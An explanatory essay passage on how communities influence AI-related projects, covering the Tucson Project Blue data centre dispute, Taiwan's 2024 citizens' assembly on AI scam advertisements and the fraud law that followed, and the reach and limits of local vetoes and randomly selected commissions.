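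In June 2025 officials in Pima County, Arizona, narrowly approved the sale and rezoning of 290 acres near Tucson for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer also wanted Tucson to annex the land, which would have given the project access to city water. Hundreds of residents came to public meetings, many of them worried about water and electricity in a desert. On 6 August the city council voted unanimously against annexation. The developer then proposed to build outside the city limits and cool the computers with air. In December the state's utility regulator approved an agreement to supply the project with power.

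Tucson's residents saved a great deal of water but did not stop the project. Their objection to its electricity use remained, and air cooling can use more electricity than water cooling. The city could refuse only annexation and water, the two things it controlled.

In January 2026, Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, counted at least 25 American data centre projects that companies had cancelled during the previous year after local opposition. It also found that about 40 per cent of projects that face sustained opposition are cancelled. These figures suggest that residents have real power over construction, although companies may have had other reasons to cancel. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes delayed data centres that may still open, so it may overstate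 the investment that opponents stopped.

A refusal puts less pressure on a company that can build elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving a project would cost $50 million and a cooling system that satisfies the neighbours would cost $30 million. The company should pay for the cooling system if it thinks the chance of refusal without it is above 60 per cent. If another county offers a tax break that cuts the cost of moving to $20 million, the company would have no financial reason to pay for the system even if refusal were certain. Neighbours would do better if the counties agreed on common conditions, but they are usually competing for the same tax revenue.

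### A citizens' assembly in Taiwan

In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online citizens' assembly on false information, including scam advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and, from those who volunteered, chose about 450 people who together resembled the population. The participants discussed the problem in small groups over video. Most supported requiring online platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and holding platforms responsible if they failed to act.

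Parliament passed a fraud prevention law in July that adopted both ideas. Large advertising platforms must verify advertisers and disclose when an advertisement uses AI to create a person's likeness. A platform that neglects certain duties can be liable, together with the scammer, for a victim's losses. The government was already under pressure to act on fraud, so parliament might have passed a similar law without the assembly. Still, the participants' main proposals became binding within four months, which none of the exercises run by AI developers achieved.

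The assembly's subject helped, because verifying advertisers protects both the celebrities whose faces scammers had copied and the people who had seen the advertisements or feared losing money to them. A random sample of 450 people would include very few of those celebrities but many people from the second group. If the question had divided the public from the people whom AI imitates, such as how far satire may go, the same assembly might have served the people imitated much less well. The law also binds companies that sell advertising, so the developer of the tool that made the fake has no new duty to prevent it.

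### Who can use a local veto

A local veto is useful only to people who are affected in the same place. Neighbours of a data centre share a council and can fill a hearing. Writers whose books were pirated and women whose pictures Grok altered live in different cities and countries, and no council votes on whether to train or release a model. Refusing a data centre may make computing slower or more expensive to obtain, but it gives the developer no reason to remove a photograph from the training data or add a filter.

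Councils have a little more influence over the design of systems they buy. Oakland could make a contract depend on how long a company keeps records or whether it shares them with other police forces. But the company could meet those conditions for Oakland alone and sell the original version elsewhere. Enough cities would have to demand the same conditions to change the standard product.

Organised residents may not speak for everyone affected. Gilman notes that people with more money and education tend to attend public hearings, while others are working or looking after children. If a wealthy suburb rejects a data centre and the company moves it to a poorer town, the hearing has protected the people who attended by shifting the harm to people who may not have known about it. Evening meetings, childcare and interpreters would help more people attend. Gilman also cites studies of environmental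 programmes in which technical advisers for affected communities led to better decisions.

The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe has suggested choosing members of local commissions much as courts choose juries, and giving the commissions power to veto algorithms that public authorities want to use. Random selection would reduce the advantage of people who already know how to influence a council. But it would rarely pick someone whom facial recognition had misidentified, so the commission would also need to reserve seats for such people or hear from them before voting.
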